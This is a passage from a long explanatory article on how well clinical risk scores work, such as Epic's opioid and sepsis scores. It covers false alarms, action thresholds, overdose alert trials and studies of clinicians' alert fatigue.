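| Stricter | about 80 (3%) | about 700 | 10% |
| Actual (observed) | 185 (8%) | 2,480 | 7% |
| Looser | about 340 (14%) | about 7,000 | 5% |
| Much looser | about 1,170 (49%) | about 70,000 | 1.6% |

The score would miss about 97% of events if its cut-off were set so that one alert in ten was right, the precision Epic had aimed for. A cut-off that caught half of the events would produce about 70,000 false alarms. No cut-off in the table gives doctors alerts that are right even one time in five.

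The calculation also suggests that the very low sensitivity is about what one would expect from a score that ranks patients this well and flags only one in 265 of them, rather than a sign of a hidden fault in the software. Reducing both false alarms and missed patients would require a score that ranks patients better.

Real data from another Epic tool show the same trade-off. The company's deterioration index predicts which hospital patients will die on the ward or need an unplanned move to intensive care. In a 2024 study at Yale New Haven, a cut-off of 41 identified 50% of these patients with a precision of 6%. Raising the cut-off to 54 increased the precision to 14%, but the index then identified only 24% of them.

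### A better model with lower precision

Nicole Fitzgerald, a Columbia University researcher, told Filter that Epic trained its score on data from 2015 to 2018 and that opioids and the way people use them have changed dramatically since then. One might hope that a newer model would avoid the problem.

*Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm* (Al Faysal, Lo-Ciganic and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model, built from the records of 182,083 adults who started taking opioids between 2017 and 2022 in a network centred on Florida. The study excluded people with cancer or a history of addiction or overdose. The best version of the model used 75 facts about each patient, such as age, back pain, number of outpatient visits and pattern of opioid prescriptions. Every three months, it estimated the patient's chance of being newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder in the next three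 months.

The model had a c-statistic of 0.879, better than the Epic score's 0.815. In a group of patients kept aside for testing, flagging roughly the top tenth by risk identified 218 of the 323 who developed the disorder, or 67.5%. But that meant flagging 6,696 patients, of whom only 3.26% developed the disorder.

The paper also reports the *number needed to evaluate*, which is how many flagged patients a doctor would have to assess to find one who goes on to develop the disorder. This is 1 divided by the precision, so it was 31 for this model and would be about 14 for Epic's opioid score.

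The researchers then tested the model, without retraining it, on 129,215 patients of a Pittsburgh-based health system, who were older and less diverse than those in Florida. The c-statistic fell to 0.756 and the precision for the top tenth to 2.52%, which raised the number needed to evaluate to 40.

The newer model ranked patients better than Epic's in Florida but had less than half the precision, mainly because the researchers flagged 11% of patients, whereas Epic's score flagged 0.4%. They also gave each patient only three months to develop the disorder instead of 12, and they didn't count overdoses. Precision is a poor way to compare two scores unless they flag similar shares of similar patients for the same outcome.

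Stricter cut-offs raised the Florida model's precision but lowered its sensitivity. The top 1% of patients included 52 of the 323 cases, a sensitivity of 16%, with a precision of roughly 8%. Flagging the top fifth would have caught 82% of cases, with a precision of about 2%.

*Risk factors for the development of opioid use disorder*, published in 2023, had already reported the same limit in a Swedish national risk score for people receiving a first opioid prescription. The score had a c-statistic of 0.85, and nearly 60% of all cases were in the top tenth of scores, but only 7% of the people in that top tenth developed the disorder. Three research teams working with different populations and methods have therefore found precisions between 2.5% and 7%, so the low precision is hard to attribute to one company's software.

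### Sepsis, readmission and other predictions

Opioid harms are unusually rare, so scores for more common events should perform better. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gathered 22 external studies of Epic's other prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. It pooled the c-statistics (also called AUROC for yes-or-no outcomes) and compared them with Epic's own figures.

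| What the tool predicts | Pooled c-statistic in outside studies | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.65 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Death within a year or less | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.77 |

All five pooled figures were lower than Epic's, although the difference for deterioration was trivial. Performance also varied widely between hospitals. Across nine hospitals in one network, the c-statistic of the first model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, ranged from 0.54, little better than chance, to 0.72. Studies that found poor results may also be less likely to be published, in which case the true averages are even lower.

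In most of the studies that reported precision, false alarms outnumbered correct alerts. At the same cut-off, the first sepsis model had a precision of 12% in one study and 8% in another, and it missed more than 60% of cases in both.

The precision of the tool that predicts death depends heavily on which patients a hospital applies it to. With a cut-off of 45, its specificity was 98% among people aged 65 or older, but only 70% among patients whose cancer had spread. Yet its precision was higher in the cancer patients (38%, compared with 22% in the older people), because 23% of the cancer patients died during the study period, compared with only 2.7% of the older people.

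Epic replied that these studies mostly tested its first-generation models. A spokesperson quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* said that hospitals can adjust some current models to their own patients, and that Epic already advises customers to test models locally. As evidence of progress, the spokesperson cited an independent test of the current sepsis model in four health systems. Epic (2025) also says its staff review how customers have configured their tools and how well the tools perform.

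*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) supports the claim that the model has improved. The study covered 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own patients. The c-statistic was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. With the cut-off at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new model's precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

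That is a substantial gain, but at least 74% of the flagged visits were still false alarms. A higher c-statistic also did not always mean a smaller share of false alarms. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest c-statistic, 0.92, and a precision of 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had a c-statistic of 0.85 but a precision of 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

The figures were much worse for a doctor deciding whether to act now. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and only 2% to 4% of the scores above the cut-off came within four hours of the start of sepsis. The researchers suggest silencing repeat alerts for eight hours after each one. This would greatly reduce the number of alerts but, as they note, would not make the rest more accurate.

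### Uses that tolerate false alarms

People who build opioid risk models generally accept that most flags will be wrong, but argue that this may not matter much if the response takes little effort and does no harm. Al Faysal and colleagues argue that low precision can be acceptable when a flag leads to closer follow-up, a review of the patient's medicines or a supportive conversation, but not when it leads a doctor to refuse a prescription or stop one abruptly. They calculate that a clinic with 1,000 patients starting opioids each year would have to deal with about 100 flags, which they consider manageable.

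On this view, a score may be best used to decide whom to contact outside the moment of prescribing. *Using machine learning to predict risk of incident opioid use disorder* (2020) describes an earlier model for older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme. It mentions outreach calls from case managers and naloxone distribution as possible uses.

The American health system for military veterans has gone furthest in this direction. It calculates a daily risk score for every patient with an opioid prescription and shows the scores on a dashboard, together with ways to reduce the risk. In March 2018 it told its medical centres to review the cases of patients in the top 1%, according to *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* (2019), and it planned to extend the reviews to the top 5%, starting nine months after the notice at some centres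 and 15 months at the others. The cut-off sets how many cases to review. A hospital with enough staff to review 50 cases can start with the 50 highest scores, and a good ranking is useful for this even if most of those patients would have been fine without a review.

Fitzgerald told Filter that the most promising uses of machine learning against overdose track drug use in whole communities rather than in individual patients, for example by testing wastewater. A false alarm from such a system may lead a public health team to hand out naloxone that nobody needed, whereas a false alarm from a score in a patient's record may expose the patient to stigma or leave them without pain treatment.

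The argument for tolerating false alarms depends on clinicians responding as mildly as developers intend. That is easier to arrange for a case manager with a list of people to call than for a doctor writing a prescription. Webster warns that a risk label in the record can acquire "a false authority" that changes how patients are treated.

Al Faysal and colleagues nevertheless plan to show their score as an alert when a doctor prescribes an opioid, much as the University of Florida's clinics already do in a pilot with an overdose score. Researchers in Pittsburgh are also testing overdose alerts in a primary care trial. Its protocol, *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (2026), sets the cut-off at the 92.5th percentile, which flags about one patient in 13. To limit the harm from false alarms, Al Faysal and colleagues propose wording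 that encourages doctors to monitor the patient without hinting at misuse. They also suggest showing the alert only if a patient scores high repeatedly or has another clear risk, such as a benzodiazepine prescription. These conditions would probably raise precision, but, like a higher cut-off, they would miss more of the patients who later develop the disorder.

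## When a risk score can change a prescription

Whether one correct flag in 30 is too few depends on what the doctor does in response. The *action threshold* is the probability of harm above which acting is better than not acting. It is far lower for offering a cheap antidote than for refusing to prescribe a painkiller.

### Working out the action threshold

Let p be the probability that a patient will come to harm if the doctor does nothing. Acting has a benefit, B, for a patient who would otherwise come to harm, and a cost, H, for a patient who would have been fine anyway. The doctor can't tell which kind of patient this is, so on average acting gains pB and loses (1 − p)H. It is worthwhile if

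pB > (1 − p)H

Adding pH to both sides gives p(B + H) > H, so the doctor should act if

p > H ÷ (H + B)

The threshold is 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm, and 1% if it is 99 times the harm. Pauker and Kassirer devised this rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write it in the equivalent form 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit and H is the harm, which shows that only the ratio of the two matters.

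The rule also works backwards. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

When the harm is a future event such as an overdose, B must be the benefit of acting for a patient who would otherwise overdose, reduced to allow for the chance that the action fails. It is easy to use the average benefit across all patients at risk instead, but that counts the rarity of overdose twice, once in p, the probability of overdose, and again in B, which makes the threshold much too high.

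Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against this double counting and give a simpler formula for the risk threshold for preventive treatments, which is the treatment's harm divided by the share of events it prevents. Suppose a blood thinner prevents 80% of new clots but causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the treatment is worthwhile for anyone whose risk of a clot is above 2.5%. For a patient who thinks a bleed would be twice as bad, the threshold is 5%, so two patients with the same score can reasonably make different choices.

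A risk score helps only if it moves a patient across the threshold. Without a score, a doctor can still act for every patient or for none, and *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* argues that a model has to beat both policies to be worth using in practice. The guide cites a prostate cancer model that did worse than offering a biopsy to every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated their chance of having cancer.

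A score that only flags patients or leaves them unflagged can improve a limited range of decisions. With Epic's opioid score, for example, the risk was 6.9% for flagged patients and 0.31% for the others. The flag can change the right decision only for actions that become worthwhile at a risk between those two figures, which are actions whose benefit is roughly 13 to 320 times their downside. An action that requires a higher risk isn't worthwhile for either group, and one that is worthwhile at a lower risk is worthwhile for both.

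### Accurate alerts that change nothing

An alert can be correct and still make no difference to the prescription. The doctor may already know about the risk, may already have done what the alert recommends, or may be unable to act on it at that moment. The risk may also be too low to justify acting.

Doctors often turn down decision support because they think they would recognise the need for treatment without it. In *For which clinical rules do doctors want decision support, and why?*, Medlock, Eslami and colleagues (2017) asked 28 Dutch general practitioners whether they would switch on support for each of 20 rules for prescribing to older patients, and why. When they declined, the most common reason, given about 60% of the time, was that they could easily recognise when the treatment was needed. When they wanted support, their reasons included that they might forget (60%) and that they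 often didn't realise a patient needed the care (34%).

The survey measured what doctors expected of themselves, and people who forget things don't always know they do. In 28% of the refusals, the doctors thought the support could be useful for someone else.

An overdose warning that recommends naloxone is just as redundant if the doctor prescribed some for the patient last month.

Sometimes a doctor agrees with a warning but cannot use the remedy it offers. The doctor may be renewing a prescription between visits, for instance, when the patient is absent. *Design and development of a machine-learning-driven opioid overdose risk prediction tool* (Nguyen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes another case, at the University of Florida. An existing alert about slowed breathing from opioids offered naloxone only as an injection. One doctor would not have ordered it from the alert because they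 wanted the nasal spray, which is cheaper and easier for a family member to give.

Finally, a patient can have many times the usual risk and still be below the threshold. When the Florida team tried out ways of describing risk, the phrase "10 times higher" drew the question "higher than what?" as well as a comment that the number was impressive.

A more precise score would help only with this last problem, because the patients it flagged would be at higher risk. It would not help a doctor who already knew about the risk or could not reduce it.

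### The University of Florida overdose alert

The work in Florida led to an alert that is now in use in clinics. Hong, Wilson and colleagues (2025) describe its trial, DEMONSTRATE, in *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial*. The trial began in 13 primary care clinics in Gainesville in April 2025. A machine learning model uses 57 facts about each patient, including prescriptions, diagnoses and hospital stays, to predict an opioid overdose in the next three months. It scores adults who have had an opioid prescription in the past year and have an appointment within two weeks, except those who have cancer or are in hospice care. If a patient's score is high, an interruptive alert appears when the doctor signs an opioid order.

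About 1 in 333 flagged patients may overdose within three months, compared with 1 in 2,600 at baseline. That is nearly eight times the usual risk, but more than 99% of flagged patients would not overdose in that time.

By the threshold rule, offering naloxone to a flagged patient is worthwhile if B is more than 332 times H. For a patient at the baseline risk, B would have to be more than 2,599 times H. The score therefore matters for naloxone only if the ratio is somewhere between these numbers. If it is lower, doctors shouldn't offer naloxone to either patient. If it is higher, they should offer it to both, and the hospital doesn't need a score to decide. (Patients without a flag have a somewhat lower risk than the baseline, so the true upper limit is higher.)

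The sizes of B and H are a matter of judgement. If each offer takes five minutes, doctors would spend about 28 hours on the 332 flagged patients who do not overdose for each one who does. Many overdoses are not fatal, and naloxone works only if somebody is there to give it, so saving one life would take many more hours. But naloxone doesn't expire after three months. If a flagged patient's risk stayed the same for a year, about 1 in 83 would overdose, and B would need to be only about 82 times H. A few minutes and the price of a nasal spray are small compared with a possible death, so offering naloxone to flagged patients looks easy to defend. It is harder to say whether doctors should offer it only to those patients or to everyone who takes opioids.

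Refusing pain relief is harder to justify. Suppose the benefit of preventing an overdose is 20 times the harm of leaving a patient in pain. Refusal would then be worthwhile only if the patient's risk of overdose were above 4.8%, about 16 times the risk of a flagged patient in Florida. Even this threshold is too low, because it assumes that a patient who doesn't get the prescription will not overdose on something else.

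The alert's design mostly steers doctors towards less drastic actions. It recommends naloxone, a conversation about the risks, and better treatment of the patient's pain and mental health. The doctors who commented on early versions worried that the words "high risk" could lead colleagues to send patients straight to addiction services. They also asked for the risk to be given in natural numbers, such as "1 in 200".

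If the record shows no naloxone order in the past year, the alert selects "Order Naloxone" by default, so a doctor who clicks "Accept" without changing anything orders it. If the record does show an order, the default is "Do Not Order", and the alert prompts the doctor to check that the patient still has the naloxone. The second version is meant to avoid recommending naloxone that the doctor has already ordered, but it still interrupts the doctor and requires a response.

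Doctors who don't order naloxone can record that the patient already has it, that the patient declined it, or that the patient isn't there or the time isn't right. They can also choose "Alert not relevant/other comment", which requires a typed explanation. The alert doesn't appear again for that patient for a year if the doctor orders naloxone or chooses "Patient has naloxone" or "not relevant". It can return after six months if the patient declined, and after a week if the time was wrong.

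The researchers plan to analyse the comments doctors type when they choose "not relevant", so they should learn more than they could from the override rate alone. But choosing "Patient has naloxone" also silences the alert for a year and requires no typing, so a doctor in a hurry could use it to dismiss the alert. The trial counts that choice as evidence that the patient has access to naloxone, so it may count some dismissals as successes.

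The main outcome for patients has a bigger weakness. Hong and colleagues count a patient as meeting it if they have any one of six favourable results, including having no overdose or emergency naloxone treatment. At the predicted risk, about 99% of flagged patients would meet it even if every doctor ignored the alert. The researchers also plan to analyse the six results separately, which should be much more informative.

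The new alert was meant to improve on an older one that suggested naloxone according to fixed rules. The older alert's triggers included a high daily opioid dose, an opioid together with a sedative, and any order for methadone. A naloxone order more than 30 days old also triggered it, so the alert could recommend naloxone for patients who had received it only weeks before. Doctors seem to have found the older alert too frequent, often wrong and not very useful.

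The university's health system has kept the older alert running, however, because it wanted evidence that the new one worked before switching the old one off. The older alert appears for patients who meet its rules but whom the model has not flagged. The few better alerts have therefore not replaced the many poor ones for doctors in Gainesville, and some who saw the new design found it hard to tell from the old.

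It is also unclear how many alerts the new model adds. Hong and colleagues expect about 1 in 50 patients with a previous opioid prescription to trigger one, but Nguyen and colleagues had estimated that about 1 in 5,000 patients were at elevated risk. One of these figures may be a mistake, or they may describe different groups.

The trial was due to finish on 2 October 2026, according to Tundra Space's copy of its registry entry, *Developing and Evaluating a Machine-Learning Opioid Prediction & Risk-Stratification E-Platform (DEMONSTRATE)*. The researchers do not appear to have published any results yet. Any results will be hard to interpret, because the clinics' leaders wanted the alert to start everywhere at once and there is no control group. The protocol plans for about 1,000 participants, including the doctors. At a rate of 1 overdose per 333 people every three months, that means about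 six overdoses in half a year, too few to show whether the alert prevented any.

### Showing a risk with and without a recommendation

Anaesthetists in Utrecht have tested whether it is enough to show doctors a probability and let them decide. They studied nausea and vomiting after surgery, which is much more common than an overdose and happens within a day, so it is far easier to find out whether a score helped.

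In the first study, Kappen, Moons and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists either to see each patient's predicted risk of nausea or to work as usual (*Impact of Risk Assessments on Prophylactic Antiemetic Prescription*). The software calculated the risk from seven facts, including age, sex, smoking and type of surgery, and kept it on the screen during the operation. It gave no advice about what to do. The trial ran from 2006 to 2007, and the analysis covered 11,613 patients.

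Anaesthetists who saw the risk gave preventive drugs about twice as often as those who didn't, and concentrated the drugs more on high-risk patients. Yet 41% of their patients had nausea or vomiting, compared with 43% in the other group. The odds ratio was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.1), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a reduction of about three percentage points.

The researchers had expected the extra drugs to work, and suggest several reasons why the drugs didn't. The score had a c-statistic of only 0.68. Anaesthetists rarely gave more than two of the four available treatments, even to patients who might have needed more. The drugs may also work less well in ordinary patients than in the selected patients of earlier trials. And the anaesthetists who couldn't see the score were already giving more drugs to patients at higher risk, so their colleagues who could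 see it probably already knew some of what it showed.

Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues then had the software recommend treatment according to the predicted risk. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) compared 1,483 surgical inpatients before and after this change. Patients at greater risk received an average of 0.5 more drugs, and the odds of nausea and vomiting fell by 40% overall and by 55% in high-risk patients.

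Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) argue in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* that the recommendation made the difference. Anaesthetists said in interviews and a survey that using a bare probability took a lot of mental effort. They usually decided about nausea by intuition, and they had to weigh the number against things the model left out, such as a patient's risk of side effects. A recommendation reduced this effort.

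That is plausible, but a before-and-after study can't establish it. Of the 42 senior anaesthetists in the second study, 34 had taken part in the first and since received its results, which could have changed how they prescribed. The benefit is also surprisingly large. If each drug prevents about 30% of cases, as earlier trials suggested, an average of half a drug more per patient should prevent about 15%. If 43% of patients would otherwise have been sick, an odds ratio of 0.60 means that more than a quarter of cases were prevented. The study's confidence interval (0.43 to 0.83) is wide enough that chance could explain the difference, but something else may also have changed.

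The action threshold offers another way to look at these results. If patients have a 43% risk of nausea and a drug prevents 30% of cases, treating eight patients spares about one of them. When the odds are that good and the side effects are mild, treatment may be worthwhile for almost everybody, so a score may add little. The 2015 study concludes that hospitals that want to eliminate nausea should use the drugs more liberally and recommend them at lower levels of risk. In 2018, Kappen and colleagues advised researchers to calculate whether a score could plausibly improve decisions before spending money on a large trial.

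Two trials should provide better evidence. Vanderbilt University Medical Center is recruiting for a crossover trial of alerts about preventing nausea after surgery, with 19,480 planned patients, according to Decentrialz's *Advancing Strategies to Optimize the PerIopeRativE Management of PostOperative Nausea and Vomiting*. For opioids, the Pittsburgh trial, *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, randomly assigns practices to usual care, a risk flag, or a flag with prompts to act. Its results are expected by mid-2027.

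### Showing facts instead of a score

An alert can also skip the probability and show the doctor the facts behind it. The PRIMUM alert, which a large health system based in North Carolina introduced in 2015, appears when a prescriber selects an opioid or a benzodiazepine for a patient with at least one warning sign. The original signs were:

- more than half of the current prescription still left (an "early refill")
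- three or more prescriptions for these drugs in the past 30 days
- two or more emergency or urgent care visits in the past 30 days at which staff gave the patient an opioid
- a previous overdose
- a positive test for alcohol, cocaine or marijuana.

The prescriber can continue or cancel. Between January 2016 and July 2019, the alert appeared in 555,626 visits, almost a quarter of those with a prescription for one of these drugs. Prescribers cancelled at least once in 18.1% of these visits. In most of those visits they prescribed an opioid or a benzodiazepine anyway, and 38,020 visits (6.8% of those with an alert) ended without a prescription for either.

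The health system counted every cancellation as a decision that the alert had influenced. Some of the later prescriptions may have been for a safer drug or a lower dose, but the system did not record enough about the cancelled orders to tell. Some prescribers probably cancelled and re-entered the same order, as the doctors in Seoul often did. There was no comparison group, and public alarm about opioids was growing throughout the period. The 18.1% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often the alert changed the drug, the dose or the decision to prescribe.

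Prescribers cancelled prescriptions after 23.2% of early refill alerts but after only 13.5% of alerts about recent opioids in emergency or urgent care. A doctor may easily not know that a refill is early, and the obvious response, delaying it, does little harm because a patient with half a bottle of tablets can usually wait. A recent emergency visit is harder to act on, because a patient who has needed opioids twice in a month may be misusing them or may have a broken leg. Prescribers also cancelled more often as the number of warning signs rose, as one would expect if they were weighing the risk.

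In 2017 the health system added an alert that suggested naloxone for patients at high risk of overdose, but prescribers ordered it only 2.3% of the time. Some of these patients may already have had naloxone, but probably not most. If offering naloxone is as worthwhile as the threshold calculation suggests, many of these overrides were mistakes.

### Support for treating opioid use disorder

The strongest trial of opioid decision support in primary care tested software that supports more than a single prescribing decision. *Clinical Decision Support System for Primary Care of Opioid Use Disorder* (2025) randomly assigned clinics in three American health systems to have the software, Opioid Wizard, or not. The 10,891 patients had a recent diagnosis of opioid use disorder, a recent overdose or a high risk score. *Pragmatic Clinical Trial to Improve Screening and Treatment for Opioid Use Disorder*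 (Rossom, 2023) describes how the software alerts clinicians and patients to a raised risk, then guides the clinician through screening, diagnosis and choice of treatment, including how to start buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction.

| Within 30 days of the first eligible visit | With the software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Naloxone order | 80 of 5,538 (1.4%) | 40 of 5,353 (0.7%) |
| Order for addiction medicine, or referral for treatment | 775 of 5,538 (14.0%) | 503 of 5,353 (9.4%) |

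The software roughly doubled naloxone orders, but that was about one extra order for every 140 patients. It had a larger effect on treatment, adding one order or referral for every 22 patients.

Among high-risk patients without a diagnosis, the software did not change how many were diagnosed. These were the patients about whom doctors were most likely to learn something new from the risk score. The gains in treatment may therefore have come mainly from patients whose doctors already knew about the addiction and needed help treating it. If so, the advice mattered more than the prediction, although the trial did not test them separately. A high score also leaves a doctor with more to do than a known diagnosis does, because the doctor has to raise the subject and assess the patient before treatment can begin.

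Many clinicians may not have used the software much. Bart, Borgert-Spaniol and colleagues surveyed clinicians in the trial and found limited use and enthusiasm (*Primary care clinicians' perspectives on an electronic health record-integrated clinical decision support tool*, 2026). Of the 55 who had used it at least once, 80% agreed it made tasks easier, but only 44% were likely to recommend it to colleagues. Clinicians with access to the software became more confident about screening, diagnosing and referring patients, but not about treating them with buprenorphine. HealthPartners, whose research institute studied the software, still plans to extend it to all its primary care clinics (HealthPartners, *intervention improves opioid use disorder treatment in primary care settings*).

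The trial found no difference in overdoses or deaths, which is not surprising given how little the software changed. Naloxone can prevent deaths but not overdoses, and the software led to only about 39 extra orders. Addiction medicine could reduce both, but prescriptions for it covered almost the same number of the 90 days after the first visit, a median of 84 with the software and 83 under usual care. To detect an effect on deaths, a trial would need many more patients or a much larger change in what doctors prescribe.

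## How prescribers learn to stop reading alerts

An alert can't change a prescription if the prescriber has stopped reading alerts. Hospitals tend to attribute this to alert fatigue, but researchers have several explanations for the fatigue, and a remedy that suits one explanation may be useless for another.

### Four explanations

Suppose a doctor reads every interaction alert in the first month of a new job, but a year later closes most of them within two seconds. The reason might be:

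- *Overload.* The doctor has too many alerts and too much other work to sort the useful alerts from the useless ones. Responses should then be worst when many alerts or tasks arrive together, and should recover when the load falls.
- *Desensitisation.* The doctor has seen the same alert so often that it no longer stands out. Responses should peak soon after the hospital introduces an alert and then decline, even if the alert is usually correct.
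- *Habit.* Closing the alert has become automatic. The doctor should get faster at it with practice, and should carry on doing it on quiet days and even after the alert improves.
- *Learned distrust.* The doctor has found that these alerts are rarely useful and expects the next one to be no better. This is the "cry wolf" effect, named after the fable of the shepherd boy whose false alarms teach the villagers to ignore him. A frequent alert that is usually right should keep the doctor's attention.

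More than one of these can be true of the same doctor, which is part of why they are hard to tell apart.

### False alarms in the laboratory

Psychologists have studied the cry-wolf effect since at least Breznitz (1984), mostly with simple alarms and people who aren't doctors. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes two later experiments. In one, by Getty and colleagues, people responded quickly if at least 39% of the alarms were correct, but slowly if only 25% were. In the other, by Bliss and colleagues, most people's response rate roughly matched the share of alarms that were correct. This is an odd strategy, because someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones will make fewer mistakes by ignoring them all when most are false and answering them all when most are true.

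Manzey and colleagues then ran four experiments with 256 students in all. The students ordered chemicals for a simulated factory while an alarm system flagged faulty containers. The system always caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only how many containers were faulty, which changed the precision of the alarms from 10% to 90%. A low base rate makes most opioid risk flags false alarms in the same way.

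In the first experiment, the students had no way to check an alarm. After some practice, they responded to about 16% of alarms when one in ten was correct, and to almost all of them when at least seven in ten were. Of the 35 students whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. Ignoring alarms that were often false was sensible here, because the students lost no more points for a missed fault than for a false alarm, and they got more of their other work done.

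In the second experiment, students could check each alarm, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared, and students kept checking nearly all the alarms even when nine in ten were false. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds changed little. But when the researchers added another task, students whose alarms were false nine times in ten began to ignore most of them again.

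A prescriber can usually check an alert too, by reading it and looking at the patient's record. These experiments suggest that low precision alone might not stop people from checking, but that low precision and a heavy workload together can. Overload and distrust may therefore be partly complementary explanations. The students' situation was very different from a doctor's, though. They spent half an hour at a simulated factory, not years receiving alerts, and the researchers told them exactly how reliable the alarms were. Even the least reliable alarms were correct more often than Epic's opioid flags.

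### Reminders and drug alerts in New York clinics

The most thorough test in ordinary practice is *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), which compared overload and desensitisation as possible causes. It used records from January 2010 to June 2013 from a network of health centres in and around New York City. The 112 clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) received about 1.6 million alerts. Nearly 1.3 million were reminders about care such as vaccines and diabetes tests, and the rest were warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders but fewer than 1% of the warnings.

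The results partly supported the overload explanation. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder. Those who received more than the median of 3.2 per visit accepted 15.8% of reminders, compared with 26.7% for the others.

About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen the same alert for the same patient that year. Acceptance of reminders also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. Ancker and colleagues could not judge the relevance of more than a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a stand-in for alerts that gave the clinician no new information. If repeats are read that way, the result is also consistent with clinicians learning to distrust alerts.

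Clinicians who saw more patients, or had more visits in a year, accepted reminders at about the same rate as their colleagues. But yearly totals mostly reflect how many days a clinician works, so they can't show whether a clinician skips more alerts on a rushed afternoon than on a quiet morning.

The patterns for drug alerts were similar but much less certain, because clinicians accepted so few of these alerts that the rate could hardly fall further. After adjustment for other factors, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners may have had less training in pharmacology and so learned more from the alerts.

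A limit on time could produce a fall close to the 30% figure even if clinicians never tired. Suppose a visit leaves time to act on one reminder, however many appear. The acceptance rate is then 33% with three reminders and 25% with four, a fall of a quarter. That is within the study's confidence interval of 18% to 40%, so the data fit a fixed limit on what a clinician can do in one visit about as well as they fit a loss of attention.

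Low acceptance could also cause repeats, as well as result from them, if a reminder returns because the clinician overrode it last time. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of the later reminders in a series for the same patient when they had overridden the first, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it. This might be habit, but the reason for the first override might also still apply. For example, a patient who refused a flu vaccine in October will probably refuse it in November too.

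Evidence from elsewhere on the number of alerts is mixed. Van der Sijs and her co-authors, in a 2006 review, and Bryant and colleagues, in a later study, did not find that override rates rose with the number of alerts. But Ancker and colleagues cite a study of interaction alerts for the blood thinner warfarin that looked at inappropriate overrides, a more informative measure than the override rate. The only factor associated with them was the number of less critical alerts that had appeared at the same time.

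### Responses to one alert over time

To look for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from the day they went live. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for people over 65, probably because by late in the season some patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

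Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, found that doctors became less responsive to alerts over time. For 36 weeks, 178 doctors received alerts about patients who might be suitable for a clinical trial. They responded to about half of the alerts at first, and the rate then fell by 2.7% every two weeks, according to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*. At the end, they were still responding to between 30% and 40%.

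The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If acceptance of a reminder fell at the rate Embi and Leonard measured, it would drop from 20% to about 14% in six months, and a study of six reminders and 46 clinicians could easily miss that. The alerts also had different purposes. A vaccine reminder helps with care the doctor already means to give, whereas responding to a recruitment alert is a favour to somebody's research. As recruitment goes on, more of the alerts probably concern patients the doctor has already asked or ruled out, so the alerts would become less useful as well as less novel.

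A Singapore study, *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022), examined habit more directly by tracking a new hospital alert about urinary catheters, which can cause infections if they stay in too long. The alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the record of a patient who had had a catheter for an extended period, and it kept returning until a doctor ordered the catheter removed or gave a reason for keeping it. Over 20 months, 1,152 doctors saw the alert 66,049 times and clicked "dismiss" 91% of the time, usually in under three seconds. Doctors spent an average of 5.9 seconds on the alert the first time they saw it and 2.4 seconds the sixtieth time.

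The researchers gave each doctor a habit strength, *H*, which started at 0 and changed after every alert:

new *H* = *H* + α(*a* − *H*)

Here *a* is 1 if the doctor clicked "dismiss" and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.05, one of the three values the researchers tried, clicking "dismiss" 20 times in a row raises *H* to 0.64. Dealing with the alert properly once then lowers *H* only to 0.61, so a habit of this kind would be slow to break. When *H* was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the doctor would dismiss the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, depending on α. This link held for doctors at every level, from interns to senior specialists.

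However, *H* is just a running average of what the doctor did before, with more weight on recent alerts. Any lasting reason for closing the alert, including a sound judgement that it was useless, would make past clicks predict future ones. The falling response times are better evidence of habit, but they are ambiguous too. In two seconds a doctor can recognise the alert but not read it. The alert fired about 35 times per patient on average, and a doctor who had already seen it seven times for the same patient had no need to read it again. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have shown that habit caused the clicks.

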